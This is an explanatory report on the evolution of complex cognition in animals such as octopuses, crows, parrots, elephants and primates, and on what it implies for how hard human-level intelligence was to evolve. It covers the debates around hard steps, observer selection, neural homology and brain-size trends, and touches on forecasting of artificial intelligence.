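# What animal minds tell us about how hard it was to evolve general intelligence

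## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Several distantly related groups of animals can solve unfamiliar problems, learn quickly and use tools. Crows make hunting tools from sticks and leaves, and octopuses and elephants also use tools. The ancestors these animals shared had small, simple brains, so the abilities must have evolved more than once. Yet only one living species writes, farms and builds radio telescopes. Biologists, astronomers, philosophers and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to infer from this pattern how hard general intelligence was to evolve. They disagree, partly because the variety of clever animals suggests that intelligence evolves easily, while the fact that only humans have done these other things suggests that it was hard to evolve.

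This report distinguishes two levels of ability. *Complex cognition* is flexible problem solving, learning, tool use and social reasoning at the level seen in apes, crows, parrots, dolphins, elephants and octopuses. *Human-level intelligence* is the capacity for open-ended cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps and improves what it learned from the last, and in time for technological civilization. Chimpanzees pass on ways of using tools, but no chimpanzee tradition has developed into anything like metallurgy.

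### Three claims about difficulty

Someone who calls intelligence "easy" may mean any of three things:

1. Complex cognition evolves easily from simple nervous systems.
2. Human-level intelligence evolves easily once complex cognition exists.
3. Engineers can easily build either one.

Clever animals are direct evidence about the evolution of complex cognition, but much weaker evidence about how hard it was to get from there to human intelligence. If apes and crows were easy to evolve and humans extremely hard, we would also expect to see many clever lineages and one civilization. Shulman's lecture slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, leave open three explanations for this pattern. Human-level intelligence may evolve easily. There may be a great obstacle between crows and people. Or the wormlike ancestor of all these animals may, by rare luck,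 have had a type of nervous system that later evolution could extend, in which case even the octopus owes its cleverness to an improbable event.

How hard a mind is to build is a separate question from how hard it was to evolve. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) sets out the usual argument for AI, which makes two inferences. The first is that because evolution produced human intelligence, producing it was not very hard for evolution. The second is that producing it is therefore not extremely hard for engineers. Each inference needs its own support, and evidence about animal minds cannot establish the second. Evolution tests small random changes in huge populations over many generations, whereas engineers have theory and foresight but far less time. Shulman gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution but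 fairly easy for a modern civilization.

### Lineages, ancestors and hard steps

A *lineage* is a line of descent, such as the one from early primates to humans. Any two lineages, traced back far enough, meet in a *last common ancestor*, the most recent species from which both descend. The last common ancestor of humans and elephants lived about 100 million years ago, and that of humans and crows about 300 million years ago. For humans and octopuses, it lived at least 560 million years ago, and Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny worm with an extremely primitive nervous system.

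If two descendants share a trait that their common ancestor lacked, the trait evolved twice, which is called *convergent evolution*. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved powered flight. Image-forming eyes may have arisen some 40 times, which led the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr to conclude that evolving an eye is not at all improbable. His inference seems fair, provided the lineages started without the trait.

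The converse inference, from a single origin to a low probability, is weaker. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) gives two other reasons a trait might look unique. The first lineage to acquire it may have taken the available niche and kept others out. Or the trait may have evolved several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out and leaving no trace. The paper illustrates the second possibility with the chloroplast, the part of a plant or algal cell that captures light. Chloroplasts descend from a bacterium that a larger cell took in more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired something very similar from a different bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists know of just three photosynthetic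 species of *Paulinella*, and if those had died out in the distant past, the chloroplast would still look like a unique event.

The last term, *hard step*, comes from the physicist Brandon Carter, who in 1983 used the timing of human evolution to argue that intelligent observers are rare. A hard step is a required evolutionary change whose expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. Suppose a change has the same small chance of happening every year, with an average wait of 50 billion years, and the planet stays habitable for 5 billion. The change will then occur on roughly one such planet in ten. If civilization depends on two such changes in sequence, only about one planet in 200 will complete both in time. Easy steps, which have short waits, hardly affect these odds. "Hard" here describes waiting times under natural selection and doesn't directly imply anything about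 how hard the same change would be to engineer.

### Why "intelligence" has no single definition

Mills and colleagues note that "intelligence" has no standard definition, and that some researchers searching for life beyond Earth have equated it with building radio telescopes. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, lists other definitions from psychology and computer science: the general factor that psychologists extract from people's test scores, the capacity to achieve goals across many environments, and the efficiency with which a system picks up new skills. Klotz prefers to treat intelligence as a judgement about how well something copes with a particular situation.

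In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam go further and argue that "intelligence" is a human label for several separate traits that happened to help our ancestors, so there is no single thing to define. In children, skilled tool use develops alongside counting, planning and an understanding of other people's minds, so when we see one of these we expect the others. In other species, these traits can occur separately. A sea otter that uses tools may have no number sense, and digger wasps use tools despite having tiny brains.

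Even if only part of this is right, the number of times intelligence has evolved depends on how we define it. If tool use is enough, the wasps qualify and intelligence has evolved many times. If an animal needs most of the bundle, only a handful of lineages qualify. If it needs open-ended cumulative culture, only one living lineage does. Requiring the ability to send signals into space would exclude most of humanity too. In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996), Mayr counted at least 20 human civilizations, only one of which learned to do this, yet nobody concludes that the others, such as the Sumerians, had lesser brains.

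In *Paleontological Tests* (2007), the astronomer Charles Lineweaver complains that people who use the radio-telescope definition make the category so narrow that only one species on Earth fits it, then assume it is broad enough to include many aliens. He has a point about the assumption, but having only one member today is poor evidence that a category could never have more. By Lineweaver's own account, only one species had a head some six or seven hundred million years ago, and much of the animal kingdom has since inherited heads from it.

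Another worry is that the line between humans and other animals is partly artificial. Mills and colleagues cite a comparative study that found no higher cognitive ability in humans without some precursor in other species, and they describe species as differing by degree along a continuum. This weakens any claim that humans have a wholly new faculty. It does less to show that the crossing was easy, since a difference of degree can be large and take a very long time to build up. Klotz also stresses that humans, who are doing the judging, have the most of whatever they are measuring. Cumulative culture is a reasonable place to draw the line because civilizations grow out of it, but people chose that line, and the count of only one crossing depends on their choice.

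### The selection problem

Shulman and Bostrom ask us to compare two possibilities. In one, most planets with life go on to produce human-level intelligence. In the other, only one in 10^1000 does. Either way, every civilization finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet, because the planets where it didn't evolve have no one to observe them. So the fact that humans evolved does not seem to be evidence for either possibility over the other. Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we should expect to live on a planet without it, so its presence in bats and dolphins is good evidence that it is not so hard. But any observer is bound to find intelligence on their own planet, along with everything it required. Crows and octopuses are more like sonar, because humans could have existed without them. This is why the minds of animals outside our own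 ancestry matter so much to the argument. How much they can establish depends on the rule we use for reasoning from our own existence, and philosophers divide mainly between two, the Self-Sampling Assumption and the Self-Indication Assumption.

### How the debate developed

The modern argument began in 1964, when the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson published "The Nonprevalence of Humanoids", a protest against the new search for life on other worlds. Simpson multiplied four probabilities: that suitable planets exist (fair), that life arises on them (much lower, though appreciable), that such life evolves in a predictable way (exceedingly small), and that it then leads to humanoids (almost negligible). He defined a "humanoid" as any organism with intelligence comparable to ours, whatever its body. At the crucial step, though, he argued that duplicating *man* would take a planet whose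 history had matched Earth's in all essentials for billions of years. That is surely true of *Homo sapiens*, but it does not follow for every organism with comparable intelligence.

Stephen Jay Gould gave the sceptics their best-known image in *Wonderful Life* (1989), a book about the Burgess Shale, a Canadian rock formation about 511 million years old that holds animals with no modern equivalents. He asked readers to imagine rewinding the tape of life and playing it again, and argued that every replay would come out radically different. Gould was less sure that this counted against intelligence elsewhere than later writers often are. *SETI in vivo* (2017) points out that in 1985 he allowed that intelligence might be an attainable niche, though he doubted that anyone could say what would fill it. He had also signed a 1982 petition, organised by the astronomer Carl Sagan, supporting the search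 for alien signals.

Mayr and Sagan debated this in an astronomy newsletter in 1995. Mayr estimated that perhaps 50 billion species had existed on Earth, of which only one achieved the kind of intelligence needed to found a civilization. He suggested that either natural selection does not favour high intelligence or such intelligence is extraordinarily difficult to acquire. Sagan replied that the search for extraterrestrial intelligence only required the "functional equivalent" of humans, meaning any creature able to build and operate a radio telescope. Many unlikely routes might lead there, and their combined probability could still be substantial. He also argued that "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". Mayr answered that bacteria, fungi and plants had done very well without smartness. Sagan objected that bacteria were our ancestors and so had evolved smartness after all. But as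 Lineweaver later explained, Mayr meant the lineages that stayed bacterial through some three billion years of further evolution.

Mayr treated each species as a trial and got one success in 50 billion, while Sagan treated the planet as the trial and got one success in one. Sagan added that Earth still had 5 billion years left (later models of the biosphere leave between one and two billion). Neither figure is much use as it stands. Most of Mayr's 50 billion species were never close to developing a civilization, so they are not independent attempts at it, and any civilization that did Sagan's calculation for its own planet would also get one in one. Sagan partly conceded this when he said that if it was improper to extrapolate from a single planet, Mayr's calculation failed along with his own.

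The most developed answer to Simpson and Gould came from Simon Conway Morris, one of the palaeontologists who had studied the Burgess Shale animals. *The non-prevalence of humanoids?* (Conway Morris, 2003) adds a question mark to Simpson's title. It is a chapter of *Life's Solution*, which describes many cases of separate lineages evolving the same design, such as sabre-toothed hunters in both marsupials and placental mammals. Conway Morris reasoned that if evolution repeatedly produces the same solutions, something like a human was bound to evolve. The blog Why Evolution Is True (2015) objected that mutations may depend on quantum events, which would make their outcome undetermined. This counts against strict inevitability but not against high probability, since a process that involves chance can still have a nearly certain result.

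Longrich (2019), in *Evolution tells us we might be the only intelligent life*, makes a better objection. The famous convergences all took place among complex animals, a group that arose only once, and they don't include human-like intelligence. Marsupials evolved counterparts to wolves and moles, but not to humans. Conway Morris seems to have changed his position. In Air & Space Magazine's *Are Humans Freaks of Nature?*, the astrobiologist Dirk Schulze-Makuch describes a later talk in which Conway Morris maintained that animals such as crows and chimpanzees will never match human powers of abstraction.

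Lineweaver divides the participants into physical scientists, who mostly expect intelligence to evolve repeatedly, and biologists, who mostly do not. The division is rough, since Conway Morris and the biologists who signed Sagan's petition don't fit it. From 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec applied convergence to machines, citing the separate evolution of intelligence in several animal groups as a reason to expect that engineers would soon produce it too.

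### From counts to conclusions

To judge from animal minds how hard it was to evolve general intelligence, we first have to count how many times complex cognition evolved independently, which depends on how much each lineage inherited from shared ancestors. The record of brain size through time then helps show whether brains tended to grow in general or only in a few unusual lineages. Finally, we have to consider the gap between clever animals and humans. If only one species reached human-level intelligence, the odds may have been poor, or the first species to get there may have prevented others from doing so. Extinct relatives such as the Neanderthals are the closest thing we have to a second trial.

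All of this evidence comes from Earth, and observers can only find themselves on a planet where observers evolved, so the result needs correcting before anyone applies it elsewhere. The dates of the major events in life's history provide a further check, because several hard steps in a row would tend to be spaced in a recognisable way. After these adjustments, astronomers can estimate what fraction of planets with life ever produce a technological species. AI forecasters also need a premise that connects what evolution did to what engineers have to do. Some add up the computation performed by every nervous system in the history of life and treat the total as an upper limit on the computation needed to find intelligence by search. Others argue that people with foresight can achieve sooner what blind selection achieved without much luck.

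## How many times complex cognition evolved

Biologists count how many times a trait evolved by working backwards from living animals. They record which species have the trait and place those species on a family tree, which they now usually build from DNA. Then they work out which ancestors probably had the trait, since a trait shared by two species evolved twice only if their common ancestor lacked it. No one can test the ancestors, so biologists tend to choose the history that needs the fewest changes, although a good fossil can show that this history is wrong.

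### A small worked example

Apes and macaques are more closely related to each other than crows and pigeons are. The last common ancestor of all four was also the last common ancestor of mammals and birds.

Apes, macaques, crows and pigeons can all learn to sort pictures into categories, so the simplest history is that this ability evolved once, in their last common ancestor or earlier. Apes, macaques and crows can also use tools flexibly, but pigeons can't. Two histories explain this equally well. Either primates and crows gained the ability separately, or it evolved once in an ancient ancestor and pigeons lost it. Each history requires two changes, so we need more animals to decide between them. Mice, which are mammals, and chickens, which are birds, don't use tools flexibly either. A single ancient origin would now require four changes, the original gain and separate losses in mice, chickens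 and pigeons, while two separate gains would still require only two.

Fossil skulls of early apes and Old World monkeys suggest that brains grew larger separately in the two groups within the last 17 or 18 million years. If flexible tool use came with the larger brains, apes and macaques evolved it separately, and the count rises again, to three.

| Threshold | Apes | Macaques | Crows | Pigeons | Origins |
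|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting pictures into categories | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| Flexible tool use | yes | yes | yes | no | 2, or 3 if apes and macaques gained it separately |
| Open-ended cumulative culture | humans only | no | no | no | 1 |

A stricter test for complex cognition can raise or lower the number of times it appears to have evolved. The number may rise if the test excludes one old, shared ability but counts several recent ones, or fall if almost no species pass.

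### Eight origins, more or less

By a cautious count, complex cognition evolved independently at least eight times, all within roughly the last 100 million years. The lineages are the coleoid cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish), parrots, corvids (the crow family), elephants, cetaceans (whales and dolphins), apes, Old World monkeys and New World monkeys.

Some cephalopods also show complex cognition. One octopus species carries objects to assemble into a shelter later, and cuttlefish will pass up food now to get better food later. The nautilus, another cephalopod, has a simple ring of nerve tissue around its gullet. It probably resembles the earliest cephalopods, so the more elaborate brains of octopuses and cuttlefish probably evolved later.

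Goffin's cockatoos make several kinds of tool and use them in sequence as a set, which researchers once thought only primates could do. Kea, the mountain parrots of New Zealand, have used sticks to set off baited traps. New Caledonian crows make probes, some of them hooked, that differ from place to place in ways the local habitat doesn't explain. The parrots' abilities probably go back to an ancestor that lived 30 to 40 million years ago, while the oldest known fossils of corvids, the crow family, are only about 15 million years old.

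Wild elephants break off branches to swat flies, and captive ones can use unfamiliar objects as tools. They also have excellent memories for other elephants. Some bottlenose dolphins protect their snouts with sponges while foraging on the seabed, a habit they learn from their mothers. Cetaceans match or beat monkeys and apes in some tests of memory and of judging what they themselves know. Elephants and cetaceans both descend from mammals whose brains were small for their bodies.

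That leaves the primates. In the Old World, chimpanzees have many local tool traditions, and long-tailed macaques open shellfish with stones. In the New World, capuchins crack nuts with stones that they carry to the site, walking on their hind legs. Fossils suggest that the ancestors of both groups had brains no larger for their body size than those of tarsiers, which are small, solitary primates that don't use tools.

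The count of eight depends on which groups are treated as separate origins. Baboons and macaques may have evolved complex cognition separately, and so may capuchins and spider monkeys. Octopuses, cuttlefish and squid probably each evolved it from the simpler brain of a common ancestor. Counting all of these separately gives a total of twelve, while treating monkeys and apes as one origin gives six.

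Some origins also add more evidence than others. Monkeys and apes inherited grasping hands, good colour vision or the beginnings of it, and a brain that relies heavily on sight. Suppose some early primate acquired a rare feature that made large brains worthwhile, and each group of its descendants then had an even chance of becoming clever. From three successes, we could learn something about that chance but almost nothing about how rare the feature was. Octopuses and monkeys share only what they inherited from a worm, so the octopus is much closer to an independent trial.

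### Did birds and mammals start from the same circuits?

Birds and mammals fall in between, and biologists have argued for half a century about how much they inherited from their common ancestor. The dispute is about the *pallium*, the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals, most of it is neocortex, a sheet of neurons in six layers. Birds lack this sheet, and most of their pallium consists of clumps of cells in a structure called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR). A century ago, anatomists took these clumps to mean that birds acted largely on reflex.

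Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* describes how that view collapsed. In the 1960s, the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten traced the wiring of pigeon brains and found that circuits in the DVR closely resembled those in the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. A few decades later, the anatomist Luis Puelles compared embryos and concluded the opposite, because the DVR and the neocortex grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium. Researchers remained split into two camps, one comparing adult wiring and the other embryos.

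Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 brought the two kinds of evidence together. In the circuit at issue, one group of neurons receives sensory signals relayed by the thalamus, deep in the brain. A second group combines those signals, and a third sends the result out of the pallium. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues worked out when and where each group forms. They injected chick and gecko embryos with a chemical that cells absorb while copying their DNA. The chemical labeled the neurons that formed around the time of the injection. They then compared the results with the order in which these neurons were already known to form in mice.

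The receiving neurons form first in the chick's DVR, whereas in the mouse's cortex other neurons form before them and the combining neurons form last. Birds have a second possible counterpart of the neocortex, the hyperpallium, which, unlike the DVR, grows from the same part of the embryo as the neocortex. But when a neuron formed in the hyperpallium was unrelated to its eventual function, while in mice the two are closely linked. In geckos, the upper circuit seemed to form in roughly the mammalian order and the lower one like the chick's DVR, though this came from eight embryos, too few for statistical tests.

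Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also measured which genes were active in individual early-forming neurons, 3,123 from chicks and 3,634 from mice. Inhibitory neurons, which damp down the activity of other neurons, looked alike in the two species, but the excitatory neurons, which pass signals on and make up the three stations, mostly did not. When the researchers pooled the cells and grouped them by similarity, more than 85% of the cells came from a single species in four of the six excitatory groups, but in none of the four inhibitory groups.

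The second study, by Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024), used a much bigger sample. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, a preprint later published in *Science*, built an atlas of almost 92,000 cells from the adult chicken pallium and compared it with cells from lizards and mice. Nearly every inhibitory type had a clear match in the mouse. So did excitatory neurons in at least two parts of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Excitatory neurons in most of the rest of the pallium had diverged, but some in the chicken's mesopallium, a part of the DVR, resembled neurons in the deep layers of mammalian cortex closely enough for Zaremba and colleagues to call them homologous.

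They found that neurons in the hyperpallium and in another part of the DVR start out in different regions of the chick embryo, but their gene activity becomes partly alike late in development. This also complicates Puelles's argument, because if cells in one bird can start in different places and end up similar, embryonic origin is a less reliable guide to what the adult cells will be like.

Nikolai Hecker and Niklas Kempynck led the third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*. Enhancers are stretches of DNA that help switch genes on in particular types of cell. The team used deep learning to compare them and found that the enhancers of inhibitory neurons and of non-neuronal cells are very similar across birds and mammals. According to Quanta Magazine, mice, chickens and humans also share some stretches of DNA that influence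 how the neocortex or the DVR develops.

This evidence settles the dispute only if an inherited circuit still develops in the inherited way, which Rueda-Alaña and colleagues openly assume. Evolution can change how an embryo builds a structure without much changing the result, so an old circuit might now develop in a new way. They give two reasons to doubt that this happened. When they applied the same dating method to the cerebellum, which birds and mammals certainly inherited, its circuits formed in the same order across species. And nobody has confirmed a three-station circuit in the pallium of fish or amphibians. The first reason is stronger, because we'd also expect amphibians to lack the circuit if it arose after their line split off but before birds and mammals diverged. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues consider common inheritance unlikely but accept that they haven't ruled it out. They also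 used a mathematical model to show that the two developmental schedules can lead to similar spontaneous activity, which is consistent with both convergence and inheritance.

Outside experts disagreed about what the results showed. Maria Tosches, who studies the development of vertebrate brains, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right. Onur Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thought the findings came closer to Karten's view. Fernando García-Moreno, senior author on the chick, mouse and gecko study, said Puelles and Karten were both right.

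The count depends little on whether birds and mammals inherited their circuits from a common ancestor. Chickens have the circuits too but don't make tools, so the circuits alone don't produce complex cognition. Even if the common ancestor had a complete three-station circuit, crows, parrots and apes would have evolved their abilities long after it died. The 2025 studies bear on how independent those origins were. Birds and mammals seem to have inherited a set of inhibitory neurons, much of a hippocampus and various genetic switches, then evolved most of their excitatory wiring separately. Comparing crows with apes is therefore more informative than Karten's theory implied. The findings don't make the origins in crows and parrots any more independent of each other, since both started with the bird version of the wiring.

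### Crows, cephalopods and bees

One weakness of the forebrain studies is that none of the animals in them was especially clever. *Crows Can Make Decisions Based on Visual Information at Lightning Speed* (Bassi, 2026) describes an experiment that partly addresses this. Two crows judged whether dots on a screen were drifting left or right while other dots moved at random as a distraction. The crows decided about twice as fast as humans do, and the circuitry they used seems to resemble that of primates. This suggests that the similarity extends to how the circuits work in a bird that does solve hard problems. It doesn't add to the count, because crows were already on the list. The experiment also tested only two crows, on a task much simpler than making a hook.

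*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 species and tested predictions registered in advance. Species that live in shallow water or on the seafloor had larger brains, while measures of sociality were unrelated to brain size. Many octopuses live alone, breed once and die young, and some eat each other, so the young have little opportunity to learn from their elders. In primates, by contrast, a popular explanation for large brains is the *social brain hypothesis*, which holds that they evolved to cope with life in groups. The cephalopod result is evidence against all eight origins on the list having depended on social life, in which case they might all reflect one unusual circumstance.

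Basava and colleagues warn that these are correlations and don't show that a complicated habitat causes brains to grow. Brain size is also only a rough measure of what an animal can do. Still, the result weakens the claim that complex cognition requires a society, as do earlier studies of other groups. Among African mole-rats and among reptiles, for instance, solitary species have larger brains than social ones. A large brain seems to be useful enough to evolve for more than one reason, which is weak evidence that complex cognition evolves easily.

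Bumblebees are the best candidates for a ninth origin. Researchers have taught them to pull strings and to roll a small ball to a target for sugar water. Bees that had watched a trained bee move the farthest of three balls often moved the nearest one instead, so they had learned more than a sequence of movements. They do this with about a million neurons, compared with tens of billions in a human. Bees meet the standard of learning a new task by watching and then improving on it, but they have shown much less of the range of problem solving seen in apes, crows and parrots, so the cautious count leaves them out. Including them would add another origin very distant from the vertebrates, though no more distant than the octopus, because insects and cephalopods are more closely related to each other than either group is to us.

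### The objection that it is all one branch

Lineweaver makes a stronger version of Longrich's objection that the famous convergences all took place among complex animals. Hundreds of other major lineages, most of them microbes, have evolved for billions of years without producing eyes, wings or clever brains. Lineweaver infers that the animals that did produce them used machinery inherited from a common ancestor. If so, counting these animals as separate successes would overstate how many times the traits evolved independently.

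Eyes are the best-understood example of this. The forty or so origins of image-forming eyes are weaker evidence that eyes are easy to evolve than the number suggests, because they were not fully independent. Animal eyes detect light with opsins, a family of proteins that probably arose once, before most of the major animal groups separated. A gene called PAX6 also helps to start eye development in animals as different as flies and mice. In 1995 biologists switched on the mouse version of this gene in parts of fly larvae that normally become legs or wings, and the flies grew extra eyes there. These were faceted fly eyes, so the mouse gene had evidently set off a programme that the fly already had.

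Biologists call this *deep homology*, meaning that traits which evolved separately use genes or cell types inherited from a common ancestor. Sharing PAX6 doesn't show that the ancestor had a proper eye, because the gene also helps to build the brain and the nose. The ancestor may have used it for something more general at the front end of the body. Octopus and vertebrate eyes evolved separately, although they share some of these inherited components. Both have a lens and a retina, but the light-sensitive cells face towards the light in octopuses and away from it in vertebrates.

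The chance that a living planet evolves eyes is the chance that the basic parts evolve, multiplied by the chance that eyes follow once the parts exist. The objection is that forty origins suggest the second probability is high but give no evidence about the first, which could be one in two or one in a billion.

Shared ancestry makes it hard to treat the vertebrate origins of complex cognition as fully independent, which is a serious problem because they account for seven of the eight origins. The inhibitory neurons that chicks share with mice also occur in turtles, lizards, amphibians and even lampreys, jawless fish that are among our most distant vertebrate relatives. If the evolution of the vertebrate brain was an unlikely event, all seven origins depended on it.

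The octopus shows that complex cognition can evolve without whatever luck went into the vertebrate brain. Its last common ancestor with the vertebrates may have had no brain, and certainly had nothing like the three-part brain that birds and mammals share. An octopus's brain surrounds its gullet, and most of its neurons are in its arms. Tosches described octopus intelligence to Quanta Magazine as "completely independent" of ours, apart from being made of neurons.

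That answers the objection for brains, but not for anything that evolved earlier. Octopuses and humans both inherited nerve cells, the chemicals those cells signal with and the genes that lay out an animal body from their common ancestor. So the octopus doesn't rule out Shulman's suggestion that this ancestor had, by rare luck, an unusually promising nervous system. A second origin of neurons would help answer the objection for nerve cells. Some biologists think that comb jellies, a group of transparent sea animals, evolved nerve cells separately from other animals, but others dispute this, and comb jellies aren't known for problem solving.

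Even apart from common ancestry, origins may not be independent, because one lineage can affect how another evolves. The ancestors of octopuses lost their shells in seas where fish were becoming more capable, and one long-standing explanation for octopuses' large brains is that fish hunted them. Squid and cuttlefish faced the same threat. If that explanation is right, octopus intelligence evolved partly because of vertebrates. A similar link could exist on land, where birds and mammals compete for food and eat each other's young, although most birds and mammals have lived that way without becoming especially clever.

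The count is therefore good evidence about what tends to happen on a planet that already has animals with nerve cells, but Lineweaver is right to insist that it is almost no evidence about what happens on a planet with only microbes.

### Eight out of how many?

Even for planets with animals, we can't estimate the probability of complex cognition from a list of the lineages that evolved it. We also need to know how many lineages had a real opportunity to evolve it. If eight of ten such lineages succeeded, complex cognition is close to inevitable, but if only eight of ten thousand did, it is rare. Mayr's 50 billion species can't serve as the total because closely related species aren't independent trials, which was also the flaw in his calculation about civilizations. Two similar species of mouse, for example, inherited nearly all of their brains from a recent common ancestor, so they don't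 count as two separate failures to evolve complex cognition.

We could estimate how hard complex cognition was to evolve by counting the lineages that were in a position to evolve it and the time they had. Suppose there were 100 such lineages over the last 100 million years. Together they had 10 billion years of opportunity, so eight origins would mean one for every 1.25 billion years. With 10,000 lineages, the figure would be one for every 125 billion years. The evidence about the clever animals is the same in both cases, but the estimated difficulty for any one lineage differs by a factor of a hundred.

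This matters less to someone asking whether a whole planet will produce clever animals, who can treat the planet as the unit. If origins occur at random and average eight per 100 million years, the chance of having none in that time is about 1 in 3,000. But this calculation assumes that the eight origins are independent, and they aren't. If we count only three, one each for cephalopods, birds and mammals, the chance of none rises to 1 in 20. With so few events, the true average might well be one, and then more than a third of such periods would have no origins. These estimates also apply only to a planet with about as many animal lineages as Earth, with brains at about the same stage.

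The list of successes also has gaps. Psychologists have tested only a small fraction of species, starting with animals that can pick things up with hands, beaks or trunks. Manta rays have the largest brains of any fish, but we know very little about their cognitive abilities. Psychologists can't test extinct animals. Also, one of the eight origins is in the apes, our own line of descent, where we were bound to find it.

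Failures are even harder to list, because someone has to decide which animals could have evolved complex cognition. The nautilus is a cephalopod, like the octopus, and has tentacles for handling things, but its lineage still has the ring-shaped brain after hundreds of millions of years. It could count as one failure, or as hundreds if every extinct species with a similar shell and brain counts separately. It could also count as none, if an animal that can withdraw into a shell never had much use for a better brain.

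## Brain size across the history of animal life

Fossil skulls can supply some of the missing evidence about lineages that never became clever, as well as evidence about those that did, because the inside of a skull shows roughly how large the animal's brain was. Brain growth over time in most lineages would suggest that evolution tends to produce complex cognition, while growth in only a few would make the eight origins look more like exceptions.

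### Measuring a brain against its body

Large animals have large brains partly because they have large bodies to run, so raw brain mass is a poor guide to intelligence. Harry Jerison, who spent decades measuring the skulls of living and extinct animals, dealt with this by dividing an animal's actual brain mass by the mass expected for its body size. The result is the *encephalization quotient*, or EQ. For mammals, with both masses in grams, the expected value is:

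expected brain mass = 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3)

The exponent of two-thirds means that an animal eight times as heavy as another should have a brain only four times as heavy. An average living mammal has an EQ of about 1.

By this formula, a 65-kilogram person should have a brain of about 194 grams. The human brain actually weighs around 1,350 grams, which gives an EQ of about 7. A five-tonne elephant should have a brain of about 3,500 grams and has one of about 4,600 grams, so its EQ is about 1.3. The elephant's EQ is less than a fifth of ours, even though its brain is more than three times as heavy.

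### Russell's curve

In 1983 the palaeontologist Dale Russell plotted the highest EQs known from different periods, going back more than 500 million years, and fitted an equation to them:

ln EQ = 0.0135 × (531 − t) − 6.23

Here *t* is the number of millions of years ago and ln is the natural logarithm. The highest EQ doubles about every 51 million years (the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 0.0135). The equation gives an EQ of about 0.002 at the start, about 1 when the dinosaurs died out and 2.6 today. Humans are far above the line, which would take another 75 million years to reach our level.

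Russell based the curve on a handful of species that he picked. For the oldest periods he had no suitable skulls, so he used living animals that resemble ancient ones: the lancelet (a small, fish-like animal with barely any brain), the lamprey and the coelacanth. The last three points are members of our own genus, *Homo*. Russell had earlier fitted two rates to a similar set of animals, with a break about 230 million years ago. If the older rate had continued, brains would have reached human proportions 60 million years ago. At the later rate, reaching them from the simplest animals would have taken 20 billion years. These two reasonable ways of drawing the line differ so much that neither is much use for predicting how long intelligence takes to evolve.

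The idea that brains have generally grown over time has still been influential. The astronomer Frank Drake, who ran the first radio search for alien civilizations in 1960, told Lineweaver that the fossil record shows brains growing steadily in all kinds of animals. Drake thought mass extinctions might have helped brains grow, because animals with better brains cope better with sudden change.

### What larger samples show

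The extinction that killed all dinosaurs except birds 66 million years ago is a good test of Drake's suggestion. In *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues (2022) used CT scans, including 34 new ones, to measure the brain cavities of mammals from before and after the extinction. In the first ten million years after it, mammals' brains became smaller for their body size. Their brains grew, but their bodies grew faster as they took over ways of life that dinosaurs had kept them out of.

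Relative brain size rose only in the Eocene, which began 56 million years ago. It rose separately in several groups, including early primates, rodents, carnivores and hoofed mammals. The neocortex expanded most clearly, while the parts that handle smell came to occupy a smaller share of the brain. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that larger brains became worthwhile once ecosystems filled up and competition increased. The order of events fits this explanation, but skull measurements can't show what caused the change.

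A much more recent wave of extinctions fits Drake's idea better. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out around the time of the last ice age and the spread of humans. The surviving species had brains 53% larger for their size, on average. But human hunting may have caused many of these extinctions, and an animal that can learn to avoid hunters isn't necessarily better at surviving an asteroid impact.

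In birds, too, the largest relative brains evolved late. Ksepka, Balanoff and colleagues (2020), in *Tempo and Pattern of Avian Brain Size Evolution*, studied more than 2,000 living and extinct birds and their dinosaur relatives. The early bird *Archaeopteryx*, which lived about 150 million years ago, had no larger a brain for its size than similar dinosaurs, so flight evolved without an increase in relative brain size. They inferred nine shifts in how brain size relates to body size in the ten million years after the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, but only one among birds during the Cretaceous itself. Relative brain size also fell in some birds, returning to the level of the dinosaurs in some species of moa, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand.

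Parrots and corvids reached their peak brain size relative to body size only within the last 23 million years or so. Parrots' bodies shrank to about one-sixth the size of those in the group they evolved from, while their brains shrank only to about three-fifths. Corvids' bodies grew to about 5.5 times the size of those in their ancestral group, and their brains to about 4.5 times, when the usual scaling would predict brains about three times as large.

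Brain size evolved in equally varied ways in mammals, according to *The evolution of mammalian brain size* (Smaers, Rothman and colleagues, 2021), which covers 1,311 living and 107 extinct species. Elephants evolved huge bodies, and their brains grew even more than their body size would predict. Early toothed whales seem to have become large-brained for their size because their bodies shrank, and dolphins later evolved both smaller bodies and larger brains. Smaers and colleagues concluded that mammals follow 30 different relationships between brain and body size, many with different slopes.

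*Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) found a simpler pattern in 1,504 mammal species. A single curve fitted the data better than a separate straight line for each major group. On a logarithmic scale, brain size increases less steeply as bodies get larger, and the slope is about 44% lower for the largest mammals than for the smallest. If this is right, some of the 30 relationships may just be different parts of one curve. The disagreement affects which animals count as having large brains for their size, but neither analysis supports Drake's steady rise in all kinds of animals.

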